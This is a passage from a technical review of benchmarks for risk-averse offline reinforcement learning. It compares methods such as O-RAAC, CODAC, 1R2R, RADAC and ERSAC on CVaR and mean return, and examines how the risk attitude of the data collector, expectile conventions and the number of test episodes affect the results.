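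Fu and colleagues acknowledged that D4RL leaves randomness largely unexplored, and a 2022 survey by Prudencio and colleagues also listed this as a gap in existing benchmarks. RL Unplugged contains some randomness, but none of its tasks offers a choice between a risky option and a safer one either.

### Adding random penalties to D4RL

Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021) presented O-RAAC in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They describe it as the first method to learn a risk-averse policy entirely from logged data. To test it, they added risk to D4RL's running-robot tasks in five steps.

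1. Take the medium and expert logs for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper.
2. Check each recorded step for dangerous behaviour, which means high speed for HalfCheetah and a tilted torso for the other two.
3. On each dangerous step, subtract a large penalty from the reward with probability 0.1.
4. Train on the altered log.
5. Run the policy in a simulator that applies the same penalties, and report the mean return and the CVaR at 0.1.

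For HalfCheetah the new reward is

$$r_t = \bar r_t - 70 \cdot \mathbb{1}[v_t > \bar v] \cdot B_t$$

where r̄ is the original reward, the middle term is 1 when the speed v exceeds the limit v̄ and 0 otherwise, and B is 1 with probability 0.1. The limit is 4 for the medium log and 10 for the expert log. The penalty is 50 for Hopper and 30 for Walker2d, and a robot that tilts to twice the limit ends the episode. Episodes last at most 200 steps for HalfCheetah and 500 for the others. The penalties stand for a rare and costly event such as the robot breaking. Like the relabelling in ExORL, this changes the rewards but leaves the recorded states and actions as they were.

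O-RAAC has three parts. A value function learns the quantiles of the return instead of its average, so the method can read off the CVaR of an action. An imitator learns to propose actions like those in the log. A third network then adjusts each proposal slightly to raise its CVaR. The policy is

$$a = b + \lambda\, \xi(s, b)$$

where b is the imitator's proposal, ξ the adjustment and λ its size, usually 0.25. A λ near 0 gives plain imitation, and a λ near 1 brings back the overestimated values of unrecorded actions.

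The table shows results for the medium logs. O-D4PG is a version of O-RAAC that optimizes the average instead of CVaR, and BEAR is a risk-neutral method that keeps the policy close to the logged behavior.

| Robot | Measure | O-RAAC | O-D4PG | BEAR | Imitator alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | CVaR | 214 | 66 | 15 | 10 |
| | Mean | 331 | 341 | 312 | 354 |
| Walker2d | CVaR | 751 | 31 | 517 | −84 |
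| | Mean | 1,282 | 308 | 1,318 | 425 |
| Hopper | CVaR | 1,416 | 1,008 | 1,252 | 727 |
| | Mean | 1,482 | 1,098 | 1,575 | 1,081 |

The benefit of risk aversion is clearest on HalfCheetah, where the four methods have similar mean returns but O-RAAC does far better than the others in its worst tenth of episodes. The Walker2d results are harder to interpret. O-D4PG is designed to maximise the mean return, yet its mean is a quarter of O-RAAC's, and its episodes lasted 249 steps on average compared with 397 for O-RAAC. It seems to have learned to walk badly, so its low CVaR is weak evidence of how it handles risk.

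When Armengol Urpí and colleagues also removed the imitator and let the CVaR objective choose actions freely, the CVaR fell to −55, 55 and 71 on the three medium logs. A method has to handle unfamiliar actions before its risk preference matters.

They tested their approach separately in a simpler setting, where a car on a straight road has to reach a goal quickly. Each step subtracts 10 from the return, and reaching the goal adds 370. Each step above the speed limit has a 20% chance of a penalty of 25. A risk-neutral method accelerated throughout and took 24 steps, 13 of them above the limit, with a mean return of 79.8 and a CVaR at 0.1 of 15.6. The risk-averse method stayed below the limit and took 33 steps, with a mean return and CVaR of 48.0 each.

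Another risk-averse method, WCPG, learned to drive just as fast as the risk-neutral one. WCPG assumes that returns follow a normal distribution, but they didn't here because so few steps were risky. As a result, it underestimated how bad the fast policy's worst outcomes were. The car experiment shows that an agent can learn to give up average return for safety. However, all the methods could gather new data as they learned, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent can do this from logged data alone.

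### When caution also pays on average

Speeding raised the car's average return by more than 30 points, but the relabelled robots mostly have no such incentive to take risks. Each Hopper step beyond the posture limit has a 10% chance of a penalty of 50, an expected loss of 5. D4RL's Hopper expert earns 3,234 over 1,000 steps, or about 3.2 per step. Leaning too far therefore loses more on average than an expert earns, so even a method that only maximises average return should avoid it. The penalties are also not rare over a whole episode, since a HalfCheetah that exceeds the limit throughout receives an average of 20 in 200 steps.

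Results from a second method fit this reading. In *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021) introduced CODAC, which applies CQL's penalty on unrecorded actions to every quantile of the return. They trained a risk-neutral version, which maximises the mean, and a risk-averse version, which maximises CVaR at 0.1, and tested both on the relabelled robots. The risk-averse version had the higher CVaR on only five of nine datasets. It reached 976 on Hopper's medium log, against 953 for the risk-neutral version, but 902 against 1,159 on Walker2d's medium log.

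Ma and colleagues found this surprising. They suggest that the mean and the CVaR are highly correlated on these datasets, and that training on CVaR may be less stable because CVaR estimates are noisier. The two versions still behaved very differently on HalfCheetah's medium-replay dataset, where the risk-averse policy broke the speed limit in 11% of steps and the risk-neutral policy in 54%.

Ma and colleagues also built two navigation tasks. In the simpler one, a point moves through a unit square towards a goal in one corner. Each step inside a circle of radius 0.3 in the middle of the square has a 10% chance of a penalty of 50. The dataset is the training history of an online agent trained to maximise its average return. Each result below is an average over five seeds, with 100 test episodes per seed.

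| Policy | Mean | Median | CVaR at 0.1 | Steps in the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that produced the log | −7.69 | −3.82 | −49.9 | 94 |
| CODAC, risk-averse | −6.05 | −4.89 | −14.7 | 0 |
| CODAC, risk-neutral | −8.60 | −4.05 | −52.0 | 108 |
| O-RAAC | −10.67 | −4.55 | −64.1 | 139 |
| CQL | −7.51 | −4.18 | −43.4 | 93 |

The risk-averse version learned to go around the circle, even though Ma and colleagues report that the log contains no such behaviour. O-RAAC, which stays close to the logged actions, went through the circle more often than the agent that produced the log.

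However, the risk-averse version also has the best mean. Each step in the circle lowers the return by 5 on average, and the medians suggest that the detour lowers it by less, so a policy that perfectly maximised the mean would also take the detour. Ma and colleagues suggest that CQL's mean suffered because the training data may not contain the rare penalties often enough. The task therefore tests whether a method accounts for rare losses in the training data, but not whether it will give up some average return to avoid them.

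With a different penalty, maximising average return and maximising CVaR would lead to different behaviour, as in the two-choice example. HalfCheetah's reward is roughly its speed, so running at 12 instead of 10 gains about 400 over 200 steps. If each step at a speed above 10 carried a 1 in 4,000 chance of a penalty of 2,000, about one episode in twenty would include a penalty. Speeding would still gain about 300 on average, but its CVaR at 0.1 would be nearly 600 worse than that of obeying the limit.

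### Randomness in the dynamics

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, put the randomness into what happens next, and left the reward rule alone. They also questioned whether a method needs separate safeguards against bad luck and against missing data. Their method, 1R2R, handles both with one mechanism:

1. It learns seven models of the environment from the log and keeps the best five.
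2. Starting from a logged state, it draws ten possible next states from the models.
3. It discards the best of the ten and continues from one of the rest.
4. It trains the policy on a half-and-half mixture of the log and these pessimistic predictions.

For an action missing from the log, the models disagree, so the ten predictions are spread out. For a gamble that the log covers well, the models agree that the outcome varies, and the predictions are spread out again. If all the distributions are bell curves, the CVaR of the next state's value falls below its mean by an amount proportional to

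$$\sqrt{\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

where σ_E measures epistemic uncertainty, the disagreement between models, and σ_A measures aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that all the models predict. An action with σ_E = 4 and σ_A = 0 gets exactly the same penalty as one with σ_E = 0 and σ_A = 4. Rigter and colleagues consider this an advantage because a bad outcome is bad whatever its source. They also note that separate settings for the two might work better when a method estimates one of them poorly.

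Rigter and colleagues' first random environment adds wind to Hopper and Walker2d. The wind is a horizontal force whose strength drifts randomly, up to 2.5 or 5 newtons for Hopper and 7 or 12 for Walker2d. They recorded new medium, medium-replay and medium-expert logs in the wind. The table shows mean normalised scores on the medium-replay logs for two methods that do well without wind.

| Robot | Method | No wind | Moderate wind | Strong wind |
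|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | IQL | 94.7 | −0.5 | 15.1 |
| Hopper | CQL | 97.0 | 66.9 | 96.7 |
| Walker2d | IQL | 73.9 | 16.2 | −0.1 |
| Walker2d | CQL | 88.2 | 50.1 | 61.1 |

IQL's collapse led Rigter and colleagues to warn against relying on deterministic benchmarks. Randomness is probably not the only cause of the collapse, since the windy logs came from newly trained agents and each level of wind has its own expert reference. Their statement that IQL does very poorly on all the random tasks is also too strong, because IQL had the highest CVaR of any method, 75.0, on Hopper's medium-expert log in moderate wind. Still, nobody could have predicted the difference between IQL and CQL on the medium-replay logs from the scores without wind.

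1R2R had the best CVaR on most medium-replay logs, but risk-neutral methods often beat it on the medium-expert logs. On Walker2d's medium-expert log with strong wind, for example, TD3+BC scored 60.2 and 1R2R scored 10.8.

Rigter and colleagues also created two tasks outside robotics. In currency exchange, the agent must convert 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline while the exchange rate moves at random. Waiting may bring a better rate, but the agent may have to convert at a bad one at the deadline. The log comes from a policy that converts random amounts at random times. In the HIV task, the agent sets the doses of two drugs every 20 days for 1,000 days, and each drug's effectiveness varies at random. The log is the training history of a partly trained agent. RAMBO, in the table below, is an earlier model-based method that maximises the mean return.

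| Method | Currency, mean | Currency, CVaR | HIV, mean | HIV, CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 100.4 | 27.0 | 70.5 | 35.8 |
| RAMBO | 99.6 | 28.7 | 73.3 | 52.5 |
| CQL | 89.4 | 41.7 | 63.5 | 27.2 |
| 1R2R | 78.8 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 53.9 |
| CODAC | 74.0 | 67.6 | 59.9 | 26.7 |
| O-RAAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.5 |

The currency exchange task is the best offline test of risk aversion in any of these papers. The methods with the highest mean returns have poor CVaRs, and the two with the highest CVaRs have means more than 20 points lower. When Rigter and colleagues removed 1R2R's bias toward bad predictions, its mean rose to 99.7 and its CVaR fell to 31.4, so the bias was what made the policy risk-averse.

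A policy's average score can hide its risk. On the HIV task, TD3+BC's mean is only 3 points below 1R2R's, but its CVaR is 18 points lower. This task has little trade-off between mean and CVaR, though, since RAMBO comes close to 1R2R on both without accounting for risk.

Rigter and colleagues train 1R2R on one kind of risk and score it on another. During training, the method is pessimistic about every step, which is known as dynamic risk. The score, CVaR over whole episodes, measures static risk. This step-by-step pessimism compounds. If each step has two equally likely outcomes and the method plans for the worse half, over ten steps it plans for ten bad outcomes in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Rigter and colleagues therefore used mild settings at each step, between 0.5 and 0.9, and chose among them by running policies in the simulator and comparing their episode CVaR. They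 acknowledge that there is no clear way to evaluate dynamic risk directly.

### Expressive policies in 2025 and 2026

More recently, Fukazawa and colleagues used the relabelled robots to test a method meant to learn a policy that can represent several separate ways of acting and still avoid bad outcomes. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2025 and at the ICML conference in 2026. The main version of the method, RADAC, generates actions with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action in a few steps. RADAC trains this model to imitate the log and raise the CVaR at 0.1 at the same time.

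O-RAAC's small adjustments can push an action outside the range the log covers, for instance into the gap between two recorded ways of acting. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert log, Fukazawa and colleagues counted 29% of O-RAAC's actions as unfamiliar, compared with 1.2% of RADAC's. The figure was 35% for UDAC, a 2025 successor to O-RAAC that uses a diffusion model to imitate the recorded actions.

Such errors matter more for CVaR than for the mean. Fukazawa and colleagues prove that if two policies differ in a share δ of their choices in some state, and scores lie between m and M, then their CVaRs differ by at most

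$$\frac{M - m}{\alpha}\,\delta$$

In the two-choice example, scores range from −31 to 9. Changing 1% of a policy's choices can shift the mean by at most 0.4, but can shift the CVaR at 0.1 by as much as 4.

Experiments confirmed that both parts of the training objective are necessary. On Walker2d's medium-replay dataset, the full method had a CVaR of 128. Imitation alone had a slightly higher mean return but a CVaR of −96. With the CVaR term alone, 63% of the policy's actions were unlike those in the dataset, and the mean return fell to −14.

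In the main results, RADAC had both the highest mean and the highest CVaR on all six datasets, ahead of CQL, CODAC, O-RAAC, UDAC and two risk-neutral methods with similarly flexible policies. An appendix repeats the comparison with 1,000-step episodes and without selecting the best checkpoint from training. In that comparison, RADAC had the highest CVaR on only two of the six datasets. On Walker2d's medium-replay dataset, its CVaR fell from 145, the highest of any method, to −310, one of the two lowest. Fukazawa and colleagues point out that the second comparison removes the effect of choosing a checkpoint, but the longer episodes could also explain some of the change.

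### Why the numbers do not add up across papers

Four papers have now reported CVaR on random versions of the same simulated robots, but their numbers are not comparable.

| Paper | Source of randomness | HalfCheetah penalty | Test episodes behind each CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armengol Urpí and colleagues | Penalties | Probability 0.1 above a speed of 4 or 10 | 100 per seed |
| Ma and colleagues | Penalties | Same | 10 per seed |
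| Rigter and colleagues | Wind | Robot not used | 20 at each of the last ten checks |
| Fukazawa and colleagues | Penalties | Probability 0.05 above a speed of 5 or 10 | 10 per seed |

The average penalty for exceeding the speed limit in HalfCheetah is half as large in Fukazawa and colleagues' version as in the original, so the tradeoff between speed and risk is different. Scores have been inconsistent even under identical rules. On Hopper's medium dataset, Armengol Urpí and colleagues measured a CVaR of 1,416 for O-RAAC, while Ma and colleagues measured 768. The difference probably comes from when each team stopped training. Armengol Urpí and colleagues kept the policy with the best CVaR in the simulator and then scored it on new episodes, while Ma and colleagues trained every method for 500,000 updates.

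A small number of test episodes also makes CVaR estimates very noisy. If a bad event happens in 5% of episodes, the chance that 20 episodes contain none is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. In the two-choice example, a researcher who tries the risky choice 20 times estimates the CVaR at 0.1 by averaging the worst two results. If no loss occurs, the estimate is 9, so the gamble looks better than the safe choice. There is a 38% chance of one loss, which gives the correct −11, and a 26% chance of two or more, which gives −31.

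| Test episodes | Episodes averaged | Chance of seeing no loss | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 60% | 20 |
| 20 | 2 | 36% | 16 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.6% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | practically zero | 3 |

With 10 episodes, the "worst tenth" is a single episode. Repeating a small test many times and averaging the results reduces the noise but leaves a bias. The average over many 20-episode tests is about −9 instead of −11, because tests that miss the losses give estimates that are too high. Pooling all the episodes before picking out the worst tenth is better.

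The problem is milder for the relabelled robots, because a robot that often breaks the limit will incur some penalties in nearly every episode. It is serious for falls and other events that happen only once in many episodes, and these are what a cautious user would most want to know about.

Testing one trained policy for 1,000 episodes of 500 steps takes half a million simulator steps, which is manageable. Tuning multiplies that number, since every candidate setting needs its own estimate. All four teams chose settings or stopping points by running policies in the test simulator. The simulated researcher of Jackson and colleagues could often find a policy with a good average in a few dozen episodes, but finding one with a good tail takes many more. In a hospital, testing policies on patients to find one that rarely causes harm would harm some patients.

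### Risk measures and cost limits

Liu and colleagues' offline safe RL suite records cost separately from reward and tests whether a policy's average cost stays below a limit. An average can hide rare disasters in costs just as it can in returns. Suppose the limit is 10 collisions per episode. One policy has 9 collisions in every episode. Another has none in 90% of episodes and 80 in the other 10%, for an average of 8. Both policies satisfy the limit, and the second looks slightly safer, although its worst episodes have far more collisions than any of the first policy's.

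CVaR of the return can be high even when a policy breaks a safety limit, because the return adds rewards and penalties together. A delivery robot that exceeds its collision limit with 15 collisions on every trip can still have an excellent CVaR if it always collects enough reward to make up for them.

A risk measure makes sense when good and bad outcomes share a unit, such as money in currency exchange. If no amount of reward should justify the harm, a cost limit makes sense instead. Users who need both can limit the CVaR of the cost, which would rule out the policy with 80 collisions. Fukazawa and colleagues list explicit cost limits as a complementary direction, but none of the four papers tests them.

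### How far risk is missing

D4RL and RL Unplugged do not test for risk. Since 2021, researchers have tested for it mostly by adding random penalties to D4RL's robot tasks and reporting CVaR at 0.1. This protocol is informal and not yet standard, because each team designs its own hazards and chooses its own number of test episodes. On most of the tasks, a policy also does not need to take risks to maximise the mean return.

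The currency exchange task shows that a small simulation can separate cautious methods from reckless ones. A shared suite could start with similar tasks, with fixed logs, a published hazard rule and at least 1,000 test episodes per policy.

The logs are less varied than the methods. In all four papers they came from agents that maximised average return or from policies that acted at random. The researchers added the penalties to the relabelled logs after they were collected, so the agents never experienced them. The results therefore cannot show what a method would learn from the logs of cautious operators, which might contain no dangerous actions.

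## Varying the risk attitude of the policy that collects the data

The risk attitude of the policy that collects the data affects what is missing from the log. If a dose has a one-in-ten chance of a bad reaction, doctors who avoid risk rarely give it, so their records contain few reactions. Doctors who like risk give it to nearly everybody, so their records contain little about the safer dose.

Evaluations can therefore test two things related to risk: whether a learned policy avoids bad outcomes, which CVaR measures, and how well a method learns from data collected by a cautious or reckless policy. In the second case, the collecting policy's response to chance (aleatoric uncertainty) leaves the learner with missing data (epistemic uncertainty). A method may learn well from cautiously collected data and still produce a risky policy.

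The April 2026 paper on ERSAC (Epistemic Robust Soft Actor-Critic), a family of offline methods, introduced a benchmark that deliberately varies the risk attitude of the policy that collects the data. The paper argues that no earlier benchmark gave researchers systematic control over this attitude. None of the CVaR studies described above varied it either.

### Machine Replacement

The benchmark's clearest example is a maintenance problem with ten states of wear. At each step, the agent either keeps the machine running or replaces it. Running it costs more as it wears and can end in an expensive failure. Replacement costs 100 and returns the machine to state 1.

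The ERSAC paper computes the best policy for each of three attitudes to risk. The reckless policy replaces the machine from state 9 onwards, the neutral one from state 7 and the cautious one from state 6. During data collection, each policy picks an action at random on 10% of steps. Because there are only two actions, the recorded action differs from the policy's usual choice on 5% of steps.

The table shows how many records of each of three choices to expect under these habits in a log of 100 steps, the smallest size in the benchmark. It assumes that continuing to run the machine always wears it by exactly one state, although wear in the benchmark is partly random.

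| Choice | Reckless collector | Neutral collector | Cautious collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace in state 6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 13.8 |
| Replace in state 7 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| Run on in state 8 | 8.9 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The neutral collector maximises the average return by replacing in state 7, so a learner with the same aim has to learn to do the same. The other two logs will often contain no examples of replacing in that state, because the reckless collector continues past it and the cautious one hardly ever reaches it.

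### The expectile as a measure of caution

The benchmark sets a collector's attitude with an expectile, the statistic that IQL also uses. The mean of a random outcome X is the number z with the smallest average squared distance from X. An expectile gives different weights to the outcomes above z and those below it:

$$z_\tau = \arg\min_z \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\mathbb{1}(z < X) - \tau\right|\,(z - X)^2\,\right]$$

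The indicator 𝟙(z < X) is 1 when the outcome is above z and 0 otherwise, so outcomes above z have weight 1 − τ and the rest have weight τ. At τ = 0.5 the weights are equal and z is the mean. At τ = 0.9 outcomes below z have nine times the weight of those above it, which lowers z.

If an outcome is 0 or 10 with equal probability, the loss is smallest at the z where its weighted distances to the two outcomes are equal. This means (1 − τ)(10 − z) = τz, so z = 10(1 − τ). The expectile is 9 at τ = 0.1, 5 at τ = 0.5 and 1 at τ = 0.9.

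The same calculation applies to the hospital example, where two units of the drug return 8 in nine cases out of ten and −12 in the tenth, while one unit always returns 4.

| Level τ | Attitude | 0 or 10, equally likely | Two units | One unit | Preferred dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | risk-seeking | 9 | 7.8 | 4 | two |
| 0.5 | risk-neutral | 5 | 6 | 4 | two |
| 0.9 | risk-averse | 1 | −2 | 4 | one |

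The expectile still depends on the nine recoveries, so it is less extreme than the CVaR at 0.1, which would be −12 for two units.

The idea of training an agent on expectiles one step at a time comes from finance. *Deep reinforcement learning for option pricing and hedging under dynamic expectile risk* (Marzban, Delage and Li, 2021) uses the expectile because it is the only risk measure that is both coherent and elicitable. CVaR, for example, is coherent but not elicitable. Coherence means, among other things, that combining two positions never adds risk. Elicitability means that the risk measure minimises an average error score, as in the formula above, so a neural network can learn it by ordinary regression.

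They also explain why a risk measure should apply at every step instead of to the final total. In their example, someone who has sold an option on a stock priced at 100 buys shares to limit the possible loss. A plan that minimises the risk of the final total has an estimated risk of 26.36. If the stock is still at 100 halfway through, the plan requires holding 0.77 shares, but a seller who recalculates the risk then would want only 0.62. Including the seller's likely changes to the plan raises the estimated risk to 27.94, about 6% more.

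Applying the risk measure at every step avoids this inconsistency but is more pessimistic. Suppose an agent faces the gamble between 0 and 10 twice in a row. At τ = 0.9, the expectile of the total is 3.3, but applying the expectile at each step gives 1 + 1 = 2. Pessimism compounds over long episodes, as it did in the step-by-step method of Rigter and colleagues, so the same τ = 0.9 produces a much more cautious collector when there are many steps than when there are few.

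### Which way the scale runs

Most offline RL papers use the opposite expectile scale from the ERSAC benchmark, so a higher τ gives a higher value. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) weights outcomes above the estimate by τ and those below by 1 − τ. For the gamble between 0 and 10, this gives 9 at τ = 0.9, compared with 1 in the ERSAC benchmark. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also follows the common convention.

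| Level τ | ERSAC benchmark | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 |

The reversal comes from option pricing. Marzban and colleagues define the expectile for a liability, an amount someone may have to pay, so the worst case is a high number and a τ near 1 moves the expectile towards it. The ERSAC benchmark keeps the rule that τ near 1 means caution but applies it to returns, whose worst case is a low number.

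The 2021 preprint *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging under Dynamic Expectile* defines the expectile with its two weights the wrong way round for a liability, although its text correctly describes τ near 1 as the worst case. The August 2022 revision swaps the weights. Anyone who coded the preprint's definition for a liability would have got a risk-seeking policy at τ = 0.9.

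IQL also uses its expectile for a different purpose. It takes the expectile only over the actions recorded in a state, and averages over the random outcomes of each action. Kostrikov and colleagues separated the two because, in an earlier form of their objective, a lucky transition could produce a high target and make the action look better than it was. The benchmark's risk-seeking collector deliberately favors lucky transitions. It takes the best next action and then an expectile over the possible next states, so at τ = 0.1 it gives lucky transitions nine times the weight of unlucky ones.

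### How the benchmark generates its logs

For environments that need a neural network, the recipe is as follows.

1. Choose a risk level τ and start with an untrained policy and value function.
2. At each training step, take an action and draw several possible next states from the same state and action.
3. For each of them, compute the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The expectile of these numbers at level τ is the target.
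4. Move the value function towards the target, and move the policy towards actions with higher values.
5. After training, freeze the policy and let it act, replacing its choice with a random action on 10% of steps. Record every step until the log has the required size.

The designers do this for risk levels of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and for three log sizes, which gives nine logs per environment. The logs have 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps in CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft. In Machine Replacement and RiverSwim, another small environment, the sizes are 10, 100 and 1,000 times the number of states. For these two, the designers calculated each collector's policy directly, so its risk attitude is exact, without noise from training.

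Step 2 requires a simulator that can repeat a step from the same state. The method of Marzban and colleagues doesn't need one, because its lopsided squared error lets it learn from one observed next state at a time. It could therefore train a cautious collector on recorded market prices.

### What the learners do with the logs

The main baseline is SAC-N, which values each action at the lowest estimate in its ensemble. The ERSAC paper argues that this can be unnecessarily pessimistic. Suppose one value function in the ensemble values two actions at 10 and 0, and another values them at 0 and 10. SAC-N values both actions at 0, so it also assigns 0 to a policy that picks each action half the time, although both functions value that policy at 5.

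ERSAC evaluates the policy as a whole. One version uses the lowest value that any single function gives the policy, which is 5 here. The ellipsoid version takes the average estimate and subtracts a multiple of the spread in the functions' estimates for the policy. The table below shows the ellipsoid form that covers 90% of the functions. The designers preferred this form because it leaves out extreme estimates.

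All these learners maximise the average return and are pessimistic only about missing data. The table gives normalised scores from the smallest logs, where 100 is the score of the optimal policy in the two small environments and of the risk-neutral collector in the other two.

| Environment | Collector | Collector's score | SAC-N | ERSAC, 90% ellipsoid | ERSAC's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Replacement | risk-seeking | 86 | 80 | 88 | 8 |
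| | risk-neutral | 100 | 87 | 91 | 4 |
| | risk-averse | 92 | 85 | 90 | 5 |
| RiverSwim | risk-seeking | −20 | 37 | 66 | 29 |
| | risk-neutral | 100 | 56 | 62 | 6 |
| | risk-averse | 34 | 49 | 52 | 3 |
| CartPole | risk-seeking | 86 | 84 | 86 | 2 |
| | risk-neutral | 100 | 70 | 73 | 3 |
| | risk-averse | 83 | 73 | 78 | 5 |
| LunarLander | risk-seeking | 94 | 72 | 98 | 26 |
| | risk-neutral | 100 | 68 | 96 | 28 |
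| | risk-averse | 78 | 67 | 97 | 30 |

The collector's risk attitude matters most in RiverSwim, where a swimmer can drift downstream for a small reward or try for a large one by swimming against the current, which often fails. On the smallest datasets, SAC-N scored 37 with data from the risk-seeking collector, 56 with the risk-neutral one and 49 with the risk-averse one. With ten times as much data, it scored 92, 97 and 99 respectively.

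Results in the other environments changed in the same way. With logs ten times the smallest size, every method scored at least 92 in all four environments at all three risk levels. At the largest size, every score was at least 96. The collector's risk attitude therefore makes a visible difference only when the log is very small.

The 10% of random actions helps to explain why. In the simplified Machine Replacement example, a 100-step log from the cautious collector contains an expected 0.7 records of replacing in state 7. A 10,000-step log contains an expected 70 or so, all of them following a random choice to keep running in state 6. Without random actions, the cautious collector would never reach state 7, so a longer log would contain no more information about that state than a short one. The benchmark's larger logs therefore remove the problem they are meant to test.

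### Checking the claims about risk

The ERSAC paper reports that its methods beat SAC-N particularly when data is scarce and the collector is risk-averse. The table supports the claim about scarce data, but the results on risk aversion are mixed. In CartPole and LunarLander, ERSAC's lead was largest with the risk-averse collector, but only by 2 to 4 points. In RiverSwim the pattern is reversed, with a lead of 29 points for the risk-seeking collector and 3 for the risk-averse one. In Machine Replacement the lead was also largest with the risk-seeking collector.

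The reported gains of "up to 75%" on small datasets appear to come from that one RiverSwim log. ERSAC's two best versions scored 64 and 66 there against 37 for SAC-N, gains of 73% and 78%. Averaged over the three collectors, the best version scored 60 against 47, a gain of 28%.

That log is also the hardest to interpret. In the usual version of RiverSwim, swimming upstream is the best policy, and a risk-seeking swimmer should do it at least as readily as a neutral one. Yet the risk-seeking collector scored −20, worse than random play. The three collectors' scores of −20, 100 and 34 average 38, but the designers' summary table lists 5 for RiverSwim's collectors. In the other three environments, the collectors' average matches the summary table to within two points.

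The designers also average the ellipsoid method's scores over log sizes and rank the risk levels. The average scores differ little.

| Environment | Risk-seeking | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 95 ± 8 | 93 ± 14 | 92 ± 14 |
| LunarLander | 103 ± 7 | 99 ± 5 | 99 ± 5 |
| Machine Replacement | 93 ± 1 | 95 ± 4 | 94 ± 3 |
| RiverSwim | 87 ± 15 | 87 ± 17 | 84 ± 22 |

Within each environment, scores at different risk levels differ by at most 4 points, which is within the reported spread, so the rankings mean little. But most of that spread seems to come from log size, and it can hide real effects. On RiverSwim's smallest logs, the ellipsoid method scored 66, 62 and 52, each with a margin of 3 points or less. The drop to 52 on the cautious collector's log is too large to be noise in those estimates.

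Even that fall doesn't show that risk attitude itself is responsible. The risk-neutral collector has the highest average return by definition, so moving τ in either direction lowers the average return of the log as well as changing its coverage. In RiverSwim the collectors' average returns differ enormously. A fair comparison would add a log from a collector whose average return is equally low for some reason other than its risk attitude.

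#### Collectors with nothing to gamble on

An expectile differs from the mean only if outcomes vary. When an action always leads to the same next state and reward, every draw in step 2 of the recipe is identical, so the expectile equals that value at any τ. Collectors with τ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would then have the same training targets.

CartPole seems to be such a case. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the documentation page of the software library that maintains the task, the pole starts each episode in a slightly random position and the agent earns 1 point per step. The page mentions no randomness after the start. An adapted copy of the source code, hosted by the University of Leoben, makes one random draw when an episode begins and none when the cart moves. The random start can't make the collectors differ, because the target depends only on what follows an action.

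Yet the three CartPole collectors scored 86, 100 and 83. The most likely explanation is ordinary variation between training runs, which can be large in this task, as the uneven "expert" logs of Schweighofer and colleagues showed. Alternatively, ERSAC's designers may have added noise to the simulator or drawn the next states in a way that introduced it. Their code is public, so researchers who want to use the CartPole logs should check both, as well as how many collectors they trained at each level, since one per level would be too few.

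LunarLander has little randomness. The version in plangym, a library that adapts standard environments, adds a small random offset to the engines' thrust unless the user turns it off. Wind is optional and off by default, according to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*. With so little randomness, risk-averse and risk-seeking policies should behave in nearly the same way. The risk-averse collector's score of 78 might reflect its risk attitude or a weaker training run.

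So only Machine Replacement and RiverSwim clearly test what the benchmark is for. The designers also ran their methods on five Atari games, using ready-made logs from Minari, but they say they did not vary the collector's risk attitude there. The Atari results help show whether ERSAC scales to images. Its most efficient version came first in two games, while CQL or IQL came first in the other three, mostly by margins smaller than the error bars.

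#### What the scores leave out

Every score in the benchmark is an average return, so none of these results show whether a learned policy avoids bad outcomes. A learner could score 95 in Machine Replacement by running the machine close to failure, as long as the machine usually didn't fail. The task would be a good test of whether policies avoid bad outcomes because it penalizes failure heavily.

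Measuring the CVaR at 0.1 as well would take almost no extra computation. The designers describe 100 test episodes per policy in one place and 1,000 in another. If they ran 1,000, they could compute the CVaR from the returns they already have. They list risk-aware objectives as future work.

### Crossing the collector's attitude with the learner's

The two senses of risk interact, so testing them separately can give the wrong answer. Suppose two wards each treat 100 similar patients. On the cautious ward, 95 patients receive one unit and 5 receive two. On the reckless ward, the numbers are reversed. If each patient on two units has a 10% chance of a bad reaction, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the cautious ward records no bad reactions to that dose.

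In that case, two units look safer and better than they are. The table shows what a learner would choose if it took the records at face value.

| Log | Learner maximising the mean | Learner maximising CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious ward, no reaction recorded | two units | two units |
| Reckless ward | two units | one unit |

The risk-averse learner picks the dangerous dose when it learns from careful doctors and the safe dose when it learns from careless ones, because it can only avoid harms that appear in the logged data.

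Most offline methods avoid relying on sparse records. On the cautious ward's log, a method that avoids rarely recorded doses would probably choose one unit and look careful without having learned anything about the reaction. This may be common. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues found that on many benchmark datasets offline methods learn good and safe policies even when the reward labels are wrong, for example zero everywhere or the negative of the true reward. A policy can't learn from such labels which outcomes are bad, so its safety has to come from the data and the method's tendency to stay close to it.

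A crossed design would separate these effects by varying the collector and the learner independently. One version, for Machine Replacement, could look like this.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Collector's attitude | τ of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 | 3 |
| Random actions while recording | none or 10% | 2 |
| Log size | 100 or 10,000 steps | 2 |
| Independently recorded copies | | 3 |
| Learner | behavioural cloning, SAC-N, CODAC for the mean, CODAC for CVaR | 4 |
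| Training seeds | | 5 |

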